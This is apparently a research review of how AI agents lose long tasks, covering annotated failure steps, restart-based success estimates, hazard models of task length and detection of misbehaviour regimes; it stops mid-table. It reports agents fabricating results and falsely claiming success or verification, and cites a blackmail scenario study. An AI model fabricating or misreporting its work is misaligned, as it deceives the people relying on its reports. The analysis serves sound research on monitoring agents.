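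That result depends on more than action types, since the classifier could also use features such as the length of messages and the rate of errors in each state. A simpler classifier that used only the frequency of each action type scored 0.553, barely better than guessing. Grouping the action types by how they related to safety raised the score to 0.696. If unsafe runs contain much the same actions as safe ones, a regime model needs emissions richer than action types, such as the content of commands or a monitor's score for each step, to detect misbehaviour.

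ATBench's labels are not enough for a direct test because each one applies to a whole run. A run labelled unsafe might contain one bad step, a long stretch of bad steps or a slow deterioration. Researchers need labels or scores for individual steps to compare dwell times or look for intermediate degrees of misbehaviour.

The obstacle is smaller for ordinary task failure, because Cho and colleagues left about 78,000 SWE-agent runs unused, far more than an HMM or HSMM with a few dozen parameters would need. Researchers could fit both models to those runs, along with a drift model that accounts for the stage of the task. The final outcome of a run still would not show when the agent lost its chance of success, which is easier to measure by restarting the agent from several points in the run.

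## Finding the step at which a run is lost

Researchers have two ways to find out when an agent lost its chance of success. They can read the log and mark the step where the run went wrong, or they can restart the agent from different points in the run and count how often it still succeeds. Nearly all of this work measures task failure, and the only misbehaviour it covers is fabricating results.

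### Three moments in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in each of their 1,184 failed runs:

- the decisive error, which determined the eventual failure and need not be the first error in the run
- lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course
- the first observable sign that something was wrong, such as an error message

In the wrong-folder run, these were steps 2, 6 and 23. All the runs came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check the final state of the machine. Seven language models attempted 89 tasks with each of three scaffolds (software that lets a model run commands and see the results).

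Half of the failed runs had reached their decisive error by step 7, lock-in by about step 12, and the first observable sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

The first two medians are about five steps apart, but the median gap between a run's error and its lock-in was only one step. Suppose three runs have errors at steps 3, 7 and 11 and lock-ins at steps 13, 7 and 12. The medians are 7 and 12, but the gaps are 10, 0 and 1, with a median of 1. The real gaps also varied widely. The error left no step for recovery in 39% of runs and more than ten in 20%.

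Zhao and colleagues point out that lock-in shows only that a run did not recover, not that it could not have. We therefore can't assume that the 39% were sudden losses and the 20% gradual ones. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 10 from which it would recover half the time. In the runs where it doesn't recover, an annotator sees an error with no recovery after it and may well put lock-in at step 10, because a single log doesn't show that the agent had a 50% chance of recovering.

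Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people independently reviewed each failed run and settled every label. They agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.78 and 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Agreement was highest on the three steps. Some of the agreement may come from both people starting from the same draft.

The labels also depend on hindsight. Zhao and colleagues gave another model only the first part of a run and asked whether lock-in had happened. Even when given the task's requirements, the model identified only 28.8% of the cases in which lock-in had happened.

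### False beliefs that persist

About 58% of the decisive errors were what Zhao and colleagues call epistemic, meaning the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it already had. Acting on an unchecked assumption was the most common kind, at 31% of all decisive errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together, mostly to answer research questions. Claude searched each run for the earliest fault whose consequences led to the failure, and the paper reports no human check of its labels. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run.

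In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. The agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and nobody mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent whose job was to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were simulated, then reported the gyms as verified. When agents responded to a problem, they usually made a new plan or tried again. No response fully removed the error, and the new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief.

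Such a belief is rather like a regime, because it begins at a particular step, lasts for much of the run and affects many later actions. But it need not be hidden, since the agents often wrote it into a plan or a list of facts that anyone could read.

These figures come from failed runs only, so they exaggerate how often agents ignore evidence. Runs in which the agent used the evidence may well have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues found that error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs. Before recovery became impossible, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs and 37% of failed ones.

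People had already marked a decisive step in 88 of the runs that Wang and colleagues used. Claude chose the same step in 40 of these runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Some disagreement is expected because the people looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude looked for the earliest relevant fault.

Sometimes no agent caused the final failure. In one part of the data, 26 of 58 runs ended when the model provider's content filter blocked the lead agent's request. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had given. These losses are sudden but unrelated to the agent's regime.

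The two studies differ on whether fabrication follows failure or can cause it. Zhao and colleagues found that agents typically began to fabricate success exactly at lock-in, and concluded that fabrication is a response to failure. Wang and colleagues found that fabrication was the original fault in 26% of runs, as when an agent reported the result of a search it had never made. The results differ partly because Wang and colleagues counted any invented fact as fabrication, while Zhao and colleagues counted only false claims of success.

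The timing in Zhao and colleagues' data may also partly reflect how annotators assigned the labels. An agent that has begun to fake its results has usually stopped trying to fix the problem, so an annotator has a reason to mark lock-in at that step. It is too early to conclude that losing a task switches agents into a dishonest regime.

### Restarting the agent from its own past

Shen and colleagues measured the loss directly, by estimating the prefix value at many points in the same run. Write *h*ₜ for the history up to step *t*, meaning the task and every action and result so far. In symbols, the prefix value is

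*V*(*h*ₜ) = P(the agent succeeds | *h*ₜ, with the steps that remain)

and the value drop at step *t* is

Δₜ = *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ)

Before the first step, *V* is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is zero. The drops over a failed run therefore add up to the initial success rate, with any rise counting as a negative drop.

The main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, eight times each. It solved 77 of them every time and 28 of them never. The study used failed runs only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times, because failures on the other tasks are not very informative. On a task the agent can hardly ever solve, for example, the chance of success is close to zero from the start, so no step can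 lower it much.

For each failed run, the procedure was as follows.

1. Run the recorded commands again in a fresh copy of the environment. Discard the run if any output or changed file differs from the record.
2. At every fifth step up to step 50, and every tenth step after that, give the agent the recorded messages and let it continue. Do this eight times with new random choices.
3. Wherever the value falls by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, test the midpoint. Keep halving the interval to narrow the drop down to a single step.
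4. Raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
5. Find the earliest step from which the agent almost never succeeds.

About a quarter of the runs could not be replayed exactly, which left 47 failed runs for the main agent. These took an average of 331 continuations each, including some that tested annotators' labels. A second agent, based on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, provided another 60 failed runs.

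Shen and colleagues call the step found in stage 5 the certified point of no return. From that step on, the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for *V* must stay at or below 15%. With 24 continuations, the limit is 10% if none succeeds and 19% if one does. The certificate applies to one agent with a given number of steps left, so a better agent might still rescue the run.

Restarting a run from a given point also restores any regime the agent was in at that point. The main agent did no separate reasoning between actions, so everything that carried over from one step to the next was in the recorded messages or the environment. All continuations from the same point therefore start in the same condition and differ only in the random choices that follow.

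### Cliffs and erosion

To describe the shape of a loss, Shen and colleagues compute its concentration:

*C* = largest drop / sum of all drops

Suppose a run's chance of success falls from 0.50 to zero in drops of 0.05, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The largest drop is 0.30 and the total is 0.50, so *C* is 0.6. Another run loses the same 0.50 in five drops of 0.10, so its *C* is 0.2. Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if *C* is at least 0.5 and erosion otherwise, so the first run is a cliff and the second is erosion.

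Random error would make the estimates of *V* bounce up and down, and each bounce would add a false drop to the total. The researchers therefore first fit the estimates with a curve that never rises, and compute *C* from that curve.

| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 47 | 60 |
| Cliffs | 17 | 20 |
| Erosion | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the largest drop | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
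| Median steps from the largest drop to the point of no return | 6 | 19 |

Both agents lost about a third of their runs suddenly. Cho and colleagues reported a much higher share, with 97% of failures being sudden, but their method could hardly have found gradual ones.

One of the clearest sudden drops in success rate came in a run on the plotting library matplotlib. The agent had confirmed a bug in the spacing of figures and was reading the relevant code. At step 6 it decided that a different part of the program must be responsible and searched for it. The search changed nothing, but the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started just before this step and in none of 32 started just after it.

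A run on the mathematics library sympy shows erosion. The agent succeeded in six of eight continuations from step 5. It then spent about twenty steps pursuing a mistaken idea about which function caused the bug, and its chance of success fell gradually until the point of no return at step 28.

In 35 of the main agent's 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The action at the step with the largest drop was nearly always unremarkable. It was a read in 81% of cases, compared with 75% of all steps. This fits the annotated studies, in which runs usually went wrong because of a false belief, and it suggests that a list of action types would rarely show when a run was lost.

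### Labels that miss the loss

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to act as judges and mark the earliest mistake in each run. On the main agent's failed runs, only 7 of the judges' 162 labels fell inside the decisive interval, the step or short range of steps containing the largest drop. Another 67 came before the interval, 45 came after it but no later than the point of no return, and 43 came after that point. For the second agent, 14 of 217 labels fell inside the interval.

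A person with a background in software engineering did little better on a subset of the runs, placing 2 of 23 labels inside the interval and 10 after the point of no return.

Some of these misses are due to the curves, since even a perfect judge would often have missed the estimated interval. When the researchers simulated their procedure on curves with a known largest drop, it found the exact step only 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time.

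The researchers also ran a more direct test that did not depend on finding the largest drop. They restarted the agent from just before and just after each labelled step, at least 16 times from each point. Of 95 labelled steps, 64 showed no drop and only 4 showed a drop of 20 points or more. With 16 continuations from each point, the test would miss a real drop from 50% to 40% about a third of the time, but it would miss a drop from 50% to 20% only about 5% of the time. Many labels may therefore mark small losses, but few can mark large ones.

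The labels do contain some information. For the two best judges, the labelled step and the steps immediately before and after it accounted for an average of 16% of a run's total loss, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. But these judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that most successful runs contain errors.

Even so, the annotated evidence probably supports the claim that failures tend to begin early. The median decisive error in Zhao and colleagues' data came about a quarter of the way through a median failed run, Wang and colleagues' median fault came at 18%, and the median largest drop in value came at 28%.

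But averages can agree when most individual labels are wrong. The median label from one judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was 23% of the way through the run, close to the measured 28%, yet only 3 of its 46 labels fell inside the decisive interval. An annotated step is therefore weak evidence of where a particular run was lost. The number of steps between an annotated error and an annotated lock-in is even weaker evidence of whether the loss was sudden, because it depends on two such labels.

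This conclusion is less certain for Zhao and colleagues' labels than for the judges'. The annotators may have done better than the judges because they looked for the decisive error rather than the earliest mistake, and used the whole run to find it. Restarting agents from before and after each labelled step would show whether they did.

### How reliable the two shapes are

The threshold of 0.5 is a convention, and many runs are close to it. The main agent has 17 cliffs at this threshold, but would have 23 at 0.4 and 11 at 0.6. If every run jumped from its initial value to zero, *C* would be close to 1 apart from noise, but it reached 0.9 in only 3 of the 47 runs.

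*C* also does not depend on the size of the loss. One of those three runs began with an estimated success rate of 5%, so the "cliff" was a drop of five percentage points. Two of the 17 cliffs, including that one, had their certified point of no return at step 0, before the agent had done anything. These two should probably not count as evidence about how agents lose tasks.

Noise can hide cliffs. Shen and colleagues tested their method on 2,000 simulated curves of several types. The method recognised 79% of one type of cliff and 97% of another, and mistook only 1% of erosions for cliffs. If real runs resembled these curves, the true number of cliffs would be between about 17 and 21, compared with the 17 observed.

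Widely spaced restart points have the opposite effect, because several small drops between two points look like one large drop. In a check on ten of the main agent's runs, nine looked like cliffs after the first round of restarts, but only four did after the full procedure. The largest drop still covers more than one step in 13 of the 47 final curves, so with finer measurement a few more cliffs might be reclassified as erosion.

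The fitted curve cannot rise, so it also hides recoveries. In one run, the agent succeeded in two of eight continuations from step 60 and in all eight from step 70. Shen and colleagues found only two recoveries too large to be noise, but they ran only eight continuations from most points, so they would have missed smaller ones. Recoveries matter for the regime hypothesis because an agent's success rate should fall and then rise if it enters a bad regime and later leaves it.

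The step limit can also lower *V*, because a continuation from step 80 has only 20 steps left. Suppose an agent has a constant 2% chance of finishing the task correctly at each step. Its chance of success is 87% with 100 steps left, 64% with 50 left and 18% with 10 left. If it never finishes, the method will classify the run as erosion even though the agent did not change.

The real agents often ran out of steps, the main one in 31% of its continuations and the second in 58%. The researchers repeated the first round of restarts for ten runs of each agent, with the full 100 steps available every time. The largest drop moved later in four of the main agent's runs and all ten of the second's, and the classification changed in two of the main agent's runs and six of the second's. With only eight continuations per point, some of these changes are probably noise, but the second agent's split between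 cliffs and erosion clearly depends a good deal on the step limit.

The losses seem to be real, whether they are sudden or gradual. The researchers looked for points in a run where starting over with only the remaining steps should succeed at least ten percentage points more often than continuing. They found such a point, after at least one step, in 17 of the main agent's runs. They made eight fresh attempts for each of these runs, and 49% succeeded, compared with an estimated average of 25% for continuing.

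### Cliffs without regimes

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success, and its next action is equally likely to take it to a position with an 80% chance or to one with a 20% chance. If it takes the worse action, the curve drops by 30 points. But the agent was in the same condition either way and chose between the two actions at random. The drop shows that the choice was important, but it is not evidence that the agent changed.

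In general, the expected change in *V* at any step is zero, because *V* already averages over everything the agent might do next. Falls in some runs balance rises in others. A curve for a failed run slopes downwards because the researchers selected a run that failed, and it would do so even if the agent's way of working never changed.

The value curve can fail to show real deterioration. If an agent became careless after step 50 in every run, the value at step 0 would already reflect that, and the curve would not drop when the carelessness began. The curve drops when events go worse than the agent's own average from that point.

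Irreversible actions are one source of cliffs. In 9 of the second agent's 20 cliffs, the largest drop came at the last step, when the agent submitted its work. In one of these runs, on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent had about a two-thirds chance of success just before it submitted. If it had run another check instead, it would probably have found the fault. Submitting ended the run, so the drop can be explained without supposing that the agent entered a new regime first. The main agent had no cliffs of this kind.

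A gradual change can also cause an abrupt one by crossing a threshold, for instance when an agent's instructions fall outside its context window.

### Regimes without cliffs

The reverse also happens: an agent can switch regimes with almost no effect on its chance of success. Take the example agent with a normal and a misbehaving regime, which starts misbehaving with probability 0.05 at each step and stops with probability 0.2. Suppose that it completes its task if it is in the normal regime at the last step and fails otherwise. With *n* steps to go, the difference that its current regime makes to its chance of success is

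0.75ⁿ

| Steps left | Chance of success if normal now | Chance of success if misbehaving now | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80.1% | 79.7% | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 81% | 75% | 6 points |
| 3 | 88% | 46% | 42 points |
| 1 | 95% | 20% | 75 points |

If an agent switches into a bad regime with 20 steps left, its chance of success hardly changes, because it will very likely have switched back by the end. The same switch with three steps left looks like a cliff, a sudden drop in that chance. An agent that passed through several such regimes in one run could easily produce a curve that would be classified as erosion under this method.

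The curves are good evidence about when an agent lost its task, and fairly good evidence about whether it lost it all at once. They are much weaker evidence about regimes and drift in the agent itself. The ratio of about one cliff to every two erosions rules out the simplest regime hypothesis, in which every failure is a single switch into a state the agent cannot leave. It is compatible with regimes that the agent can leave, with gradual drift, and with an agent that never changes and is sometimes unlucky.

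Researchers could look for evidence that the success rates leave out by comparing the agent's actions in continuations from just before and just after a large drop. If the agent entered a regime at that step, its choice of actions should change there and stay changed in continuations from later points, whereas if it only made an unlucky choice, it should keep working much as before from a worse position. The main agent's curves alone are based on 15,576 continuations, so this comparison might need few new runs if full logs exist.

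### Restarts that count misbehaviour

An agent that cheats successfully may have a prefix value near 100% throughout the run, so success is the wrong outcome to count when the concern is misbehaviour. The remedy is to make the same restarts and count the continuations in which the agent misbehaves:

*M*(*h*ₜ) = P(the agent misbehaves after step *t* | *h*ₜ)

*Thought Branches* (2025) applies this idea within a single response. In its fictional scenario, a model has the opportunity to blackmail someone. The study takes 20 chains of reasoning that led to blackmail from each of four models, then restarts the model 100 times from each sentence. Another language model decides whether each new response is blackmail and sorts it into one of six categories, from explicit blackmail to acceptance of the situation.

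The same method would work for an agent taking actions over many steps, but it would take much more work because the researchers would have to rebuild the environment at every point. The six categories would also help distinguish drift from a switch in this setting. If an agent drifted towards misbehaviour, milder forms should become common before severe ones, whereas a switch could take it straight from acceptable conduct to the worst category.

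A jump in *M* could come from something visible in the log, such as a file of answers that the agent has just opened, so it would not always be evidence of a hidden regime.

Another method changes the agent's action instead of only repeating its random choices. *ReplayRCA* (2026) requires each diagnosis of a failed run to name one step and propose a different action for it. It then resets the environment to just before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the agent continue on its own, repeating this several times. The diagnosis's score is the share of these replays in which the agent completes the task.

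This score measures whether someone could still have repaired the run, which may be possible long after the agent has lost any realistic chance of doing so alone. In the run where the agent worked in the wrong folder, a single command at step 20 to copy the pages into the repository and move there might still have saved the task. The equivalent test for a hidden regime that leads to misbehaviour would be to replace the first bad action with a harmless one and see whether the agent misbehaves anyway. If it usually does, the cause was already present before that action.

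## What success rates on longer tasks reveal about risk within a task

Estimating prefix values takes hundreds of restarts per run. Recording how often agents succeed at tasks of different lengths takes much less computation, and several researchers have tried to infer from such records whether an agent becomes more or less likely to go wrong as a run continues. Most of these data measure task failure, and none measure cheating or deception.

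### Hazard and survival

The hazard *h*(*t*) is the probability that a run fails at step *t*, given that it has not failed before. The survival probability *S*(*t*) is the chance that it gets through the first *t* steps without failing:

*S*(*t*) = (1 − *h*(1)) × (1 − *h*(2)) × … × (1 − *h*(*t*))

With a constant hazard of 1%, survival falls below one half at step 69, as Wang and colleagues calculate. But agents with very different hazards can have almost the same chance of surviving 100 steps:

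| Hazard | Survive 10 steps | Survive 50 steps | Survive 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 1% at every step | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| Rising: 0.02% at step 1, 0.04% at step 2, and so on | 99% | 77% | 36% |
| Falling: 5% for ten steps, then 0.5% | 60% | 49% | 38% |

The hazard is constant if the agent works in one regime, has a fixed chance of leaving it at each step, and fails as soon as it leaves. If drift accumulates, the hazard rises, because an agent far from its task is more likely to fail at the next step. A falling hazard suggests that the early steps are the most dangerous, for example because some agents misread the task at the start and the rest are fairly safe.

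The hazard can rise without drift. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which an agent has a 3% chance of making an error at each step, and an agent with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of failing at each step. Although the model has two regimes with fixed probabilities, the hazard rises from zero at step 1, when there is no error to fail from, to about 1.7% at step 21 and close to 3% in a very long run. If the agent also has a 25% chance per step of correcting its error, the hazard levels off at about 0.5%, and the chance of surviving 100 steps rises from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Mean-reverting drift would also produce a hazard that rises and then levels off.

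### The half-life of an agent

The best-known data on task length come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave agents 170 tasks that take skilled people between one second and 30 hours, with about eight runs per agent and task. For each agent they fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

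where *t* is the time a person needs and β sets how steeply success declines. At *t* = *h* the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is called its 50% time horizon. It was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models in the study.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation, a constant hazard for each minute that a person would need:

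*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

The time horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many subtasks in sequence, that failing any one fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes.

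If the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of its half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The human results fit less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%.

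### The case for a falling hazard

Fergus Hamilton (2026), who is not the economist of the earlier sections, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^κ)

Here *s* sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is proportional to *t*^(κ − 1), so it is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1 and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time *t* doubles.

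The estimated Weibull shape, κ, was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In their own summary, Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which on a Weibull curve implies a similar κ, between 0.63 and 0.82.

This persuaded Ord to abandon the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). A Weibull curve has an extra parameter, so it always fits at least as well as a constant hazard, but Ord was convinced because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. The change matters most where people need high reliability. Under a constant hazard, an agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks about 1/70 as long as its 50% horizon. With κ = 0.6, the tasks must be less than 1/1,000 as long as that horizon.

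The data do not favour the Weibull curve over METR's, though, since each curve gave the better fit for seven of the fourteen language models. Their estimates of the length of task an agent can do at 99% reliability differ by a factor of 20, and there are too few data at that extreme to choose between them.

If the hazard really fell during each task, accumulating drift would probably not explain most failures. But METR's data record only whether a run completed the task, not when it went wrong, and the tasks differ from one length to another. Hamilton warned that length and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data. Ord had already noted in 2025 that mixing tasks with different constant hazards would make the overall hazard seem to fall.

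### Two kinds of task

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are hard, with a constant hazard of 2% per minute, and half are easy, with a constant hazard of 0.2% per minute. The overall success rate at length *t* minutes is the average of two exponential curves, ½e^(−0.02*t*) + ½e^(−0.002*t*). The hazard calculated from that average starts at 1.1% per minute and falls towards 0.2% as *t* grows.

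| Task length | Success rate | Share of successes on hard tasks | Apparent hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 100% | 50% | 1.10% |
| 60 minutes | 59% | 25% | 0.66% |
| 120 minutes | 44% | 10% | 0.39% |
| 240 minutes | 31% | 1% | 0.22% |

The apparent hazard falls by four fifths because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones. The exit probability fell in a similar way when an analyst merged two regimes.

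Mixing hard and easy tasks can also hide a rising hazard. If the hazard at minute *t* is 0.04% × *t* on hard tasks and 0.0004% × *t* on easy ones, it doubles on both between minute 60 and minute 120. But if half the tasks are hard and half are easy, the apparent hazard across all of them falls from 0.81% to 0.31% over that hour.

With only two kinds of task, a rising hazard stays hidden over part of the curve. With a continuous range of difficulty it can stay hidden over all of it, as Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves. (This is a different Zhao from the one whose team annotated failed runs.) In the model, the chance of success on a task with difficulty *Z* is

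*p* = exp(−*Z* (*t*/*s*)^*k*)

so *k* is the shape of the hazard within a task, while κ is the shape of the curve across tasks. A given κ shows only that *k* is at least as large. The value of 0.6 that Ord cites for agents is therefore compatible with a falling hazard (*k* = 0.6), a constant one (*k* = 1) and a steadily rising one (*k* = 2). In a simulation where every task had a constant hazard, Zhao obtained a fitted κ of 0.53, lower than Hamilton found for the best models.

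METR's curve likewise sets a lower bound on *k*, which must be at least β. A β above 1 would therefore imply that the hazard rises within tasks, but neither kind of curve can rule out a rising hazard.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same tasks show how much the tasks differ, which the curve of success rate against task length does not show on its own. If the curve declines mainly because the agent cannot do some tasks, its runs of any one task will mostly have the same outcome.

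In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed is exp(−2*Z* (*t*/*s*)^*k*). A second run has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/*k*) times longer, whatever the value of *Z*. Averaging over tasks gives

P(two runs both succeed at length *t*) = *S*(2^(1/*k*) × *t*)

In the table above, two runs of a 60-minute task both succeed 44% of the time, the same as one run at 120 minutes. The factor is 2, so *k* is 1, and the method correctly identifies the hazard as constant even though the curve seems to show it falling. With the rising hazards, two runs at 60 minutes both succeed 61% of the time, the same as one run at 85 minutes. The factor is about 1.41, so *k* is 2.

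Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. No valid estimate from the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. For models with a time horizon of at least 100 minutes, most estimates indicated a rising hazard, often with *k* around 2. The entire 95% interval was in the range for a rising hazard for all five of these models in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one.

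However, the evidence for a rising hazard is fragile. When the analysis of the newer release used only tasks that people had actually been timed on, none of the ten intervals lay entirely on the rising side. The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If runs launched together tend to share problems such as a faulty server, their outcomes will match too often, and the estimated *k* will be too high.

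### Is a long task a short task continued?

Interpreting *k* as a hazard within a task requires assuming that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be if they were the whole task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption.

Success rates on tasks of different lengths can mislead an analyst who assumes that a long task is a continuation of a short one. Suppose a ten-step task has a hazard of 1% at every step, and a twenty-step task has a hazard of 3% at every step. Agents complete 90% of the short tasks and 54% of the long ones. The analyst will conclude that 10% of long runs fail in the first ten steps and that the hazard then jumps to 5% per step, even though it was constant throughout each task.

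Final outcomes usually cannot show whether it is a mistake to treat every short task as the beginning of a longer one. If success rates fall as tasks get longer, one can always draw a single survival curve through the results. Zhao proves that no statistical method based on final outcomes can then tell whether the assumption holds.

Some agent data suggest that the start of a long task is riskier than the start of a short one. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5 Air, a Chinese language model, ended 1% of short tasks but 25% of very long ones before completing the first subtask. For DeepSeek V3, the share rose from 2% to 11%. The first subtasks of the long tasks may have been harder, but that would also break the assumption that long and short tasks start out equally risky.

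*Beyond pass@1* also argues that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, because agents persist in their errors. Its example is Qwen3 30B, which completed 75.8% of short tasks. On tasks about four times as long, a constant hazard predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%, and the model completed only 22%. But the average over all ten models fell more slowly than the same formula predicts, from 76.3% to 50.5% rather than to 34%. Averaging over different models accounts for some of that gap, so these data are weak evidence in either direction.

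### Four experiments on shared first steps

Testing the prefix assumption requires longer tasks that begin in the same way as shorter ones. Zhao gave language models a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and asked them to multiply by one coefficient and add another at each step, reporting every result. The 24-step version was the first 24 steps of the 48-step version. The models used no tools, so these experiments measured reasoning errors rather than agent failures.

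Each of the four preregistered experiments used 100 new problems, with eight runs at each length.

| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Fall in accuracy on the shared steps when the task was longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, with two settings for random sampling | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
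| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 runs got the first 24 steps right when those were the whole task, compared with 573 of 800 when the task went on to step 48. In the replication, with the sampling settings the model's developers recommend, most of the longer task's extra errors in the first 24 steps came late in that stretch. Of the runs that were correct up to step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it ended at step 48.

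The longer tasks asked for more steps and put longer lists in the prompt. To separate these two effects, Zhao gave some runs the long lists but asked for only the first part of the results. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, though they added only 144 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads). Asking for more steps lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points, which could be chance. An instruction added for the comparison accounts for the remaining −3.3 points. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered accuracy by 16.9 points and the request for more steps lowered it by 11.4. So the prefix assumption failed for both models, mainly because the longer task's prompt was different from the start.

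These experiments also recorded where each run first went wrong, so they can show how the hazard changes within a run without relying on the assumption. If a task's average hazard did not increase, the chance of getting all 48 steps right would be at least the square of the chance of getting the first 24 right. In the pilot, it was on average 50 percentage points below that square, so the hazard rose on at least some of the problems.

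Drift predicts this rise, but a build-up of mistakes probably did not cause it. The hazard counts only first errors, so earlier wrong answers cannot explain the rise. It also rose when Zhao replaced the chain with independent sums. When Qwen3-8B received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate returned to about the level of a 24-step task. The new task had shorter lists and also hid the model's earlier reasoning, so we cannot tell from this experiment which change helped.

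The experiments used two small models and one kind of arithmetic, so they don't show how large the effect is for agents. But the test would be easy to add to an agent benchmark. The benchmark's designers would write a short and a long version of some tasks, both with the same beginning, and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

### Recording when each run ends

Some studies of language models record the step at which an event first occurs in each run, which gives the hazard directly. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) took questions that nine models had answered correctly and followed each with up to eight prompts pressing the model to change its answer. Across 36,951 turns, a model was more likely to do so just after an abrupt change from one prompt to the next, while a large total change over the conversation seemed to make it less likely.

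Li and colleagues call these changes "drift", but they measured them in the user's prompts, not in the model. The protective effect is also doubtful, because longer conversations have more time to accumulate change. Elsewhere the paper reports the opposite pattern, with the quarter of conversations that had the most cumulative drift lasting a median of 4.2 rounds, compared with nearly eight for the low-risk group.

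The largest study of this kind is by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent either waited or ate its marshmallow, which ended the run. The researchers ran 84,540 trajectories on eight models, in 64 conditions that combined four factors:

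- whether the agent was alone or could see what other agents did
- its assigned age: child, adult, senior or none
- its assigned liking for marshmallows: craving, liking, neutral or none
- whether it had to question itself with a tool before deciding or merely could

The study measured how long agents kept making the same choice. The rules allowed them to eat at any time, so eating was neither a failure nor misbehaviour in the usual sense.

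To estimate the hazard, Bogdanov and colleagues used a logistic regression with one term for the step and others for the conditions:

log(*h*(*t*) / (1 − *h*(*t*))) = α(*t*) + effects of the model and conditions

Across all runs, 6.2% of agents ate at the first step and 17.6% ate at some point. For agents that had not yet eaten, the chance of eating at each of the other 19 steps therefore averaged about 0.7%, or one ninth of the chance at the first step.

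The early spike could reflect a dangerous early phase, but it could also come from a mixture of agents with different constant hazards. Risk did differ widely between conditions. The odds of eating at any given step were 8.7 times as high for agents told they were children as for those told they were adults, and 5.6 times as high for those told they were seniors. When the researchers removed the personas, the early spike largely disappeared.

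The models also had different hazards:

| Pattern | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low at every step | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku |
| High in the first few steps, then low | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek 3.1 |
| High at the start and again after about step 14 | Llama 3.1 8B, Devstral Small |

The late rise in Llama and Devstral is the most informative of these patterns, because a mixture of agents with constant hazards can only produce a hazard that falls or stays level. Some of these agents must therefore have become more likely to eat as the run went on. This could be gradual drift, a switch that tends to happen late, or a response to the prompt, which showed the agent at every step how many of the 20 minutes had passed.

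Bogdanov and colleagues also compared the reasons agents gave just before eating. A language model sorted 13,780 of these reasons into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 200 (Cohen's kappa 0.83).

| Stated reason | Steps 0 to 5 | Steps 14 to 19 |
|---|---|---|
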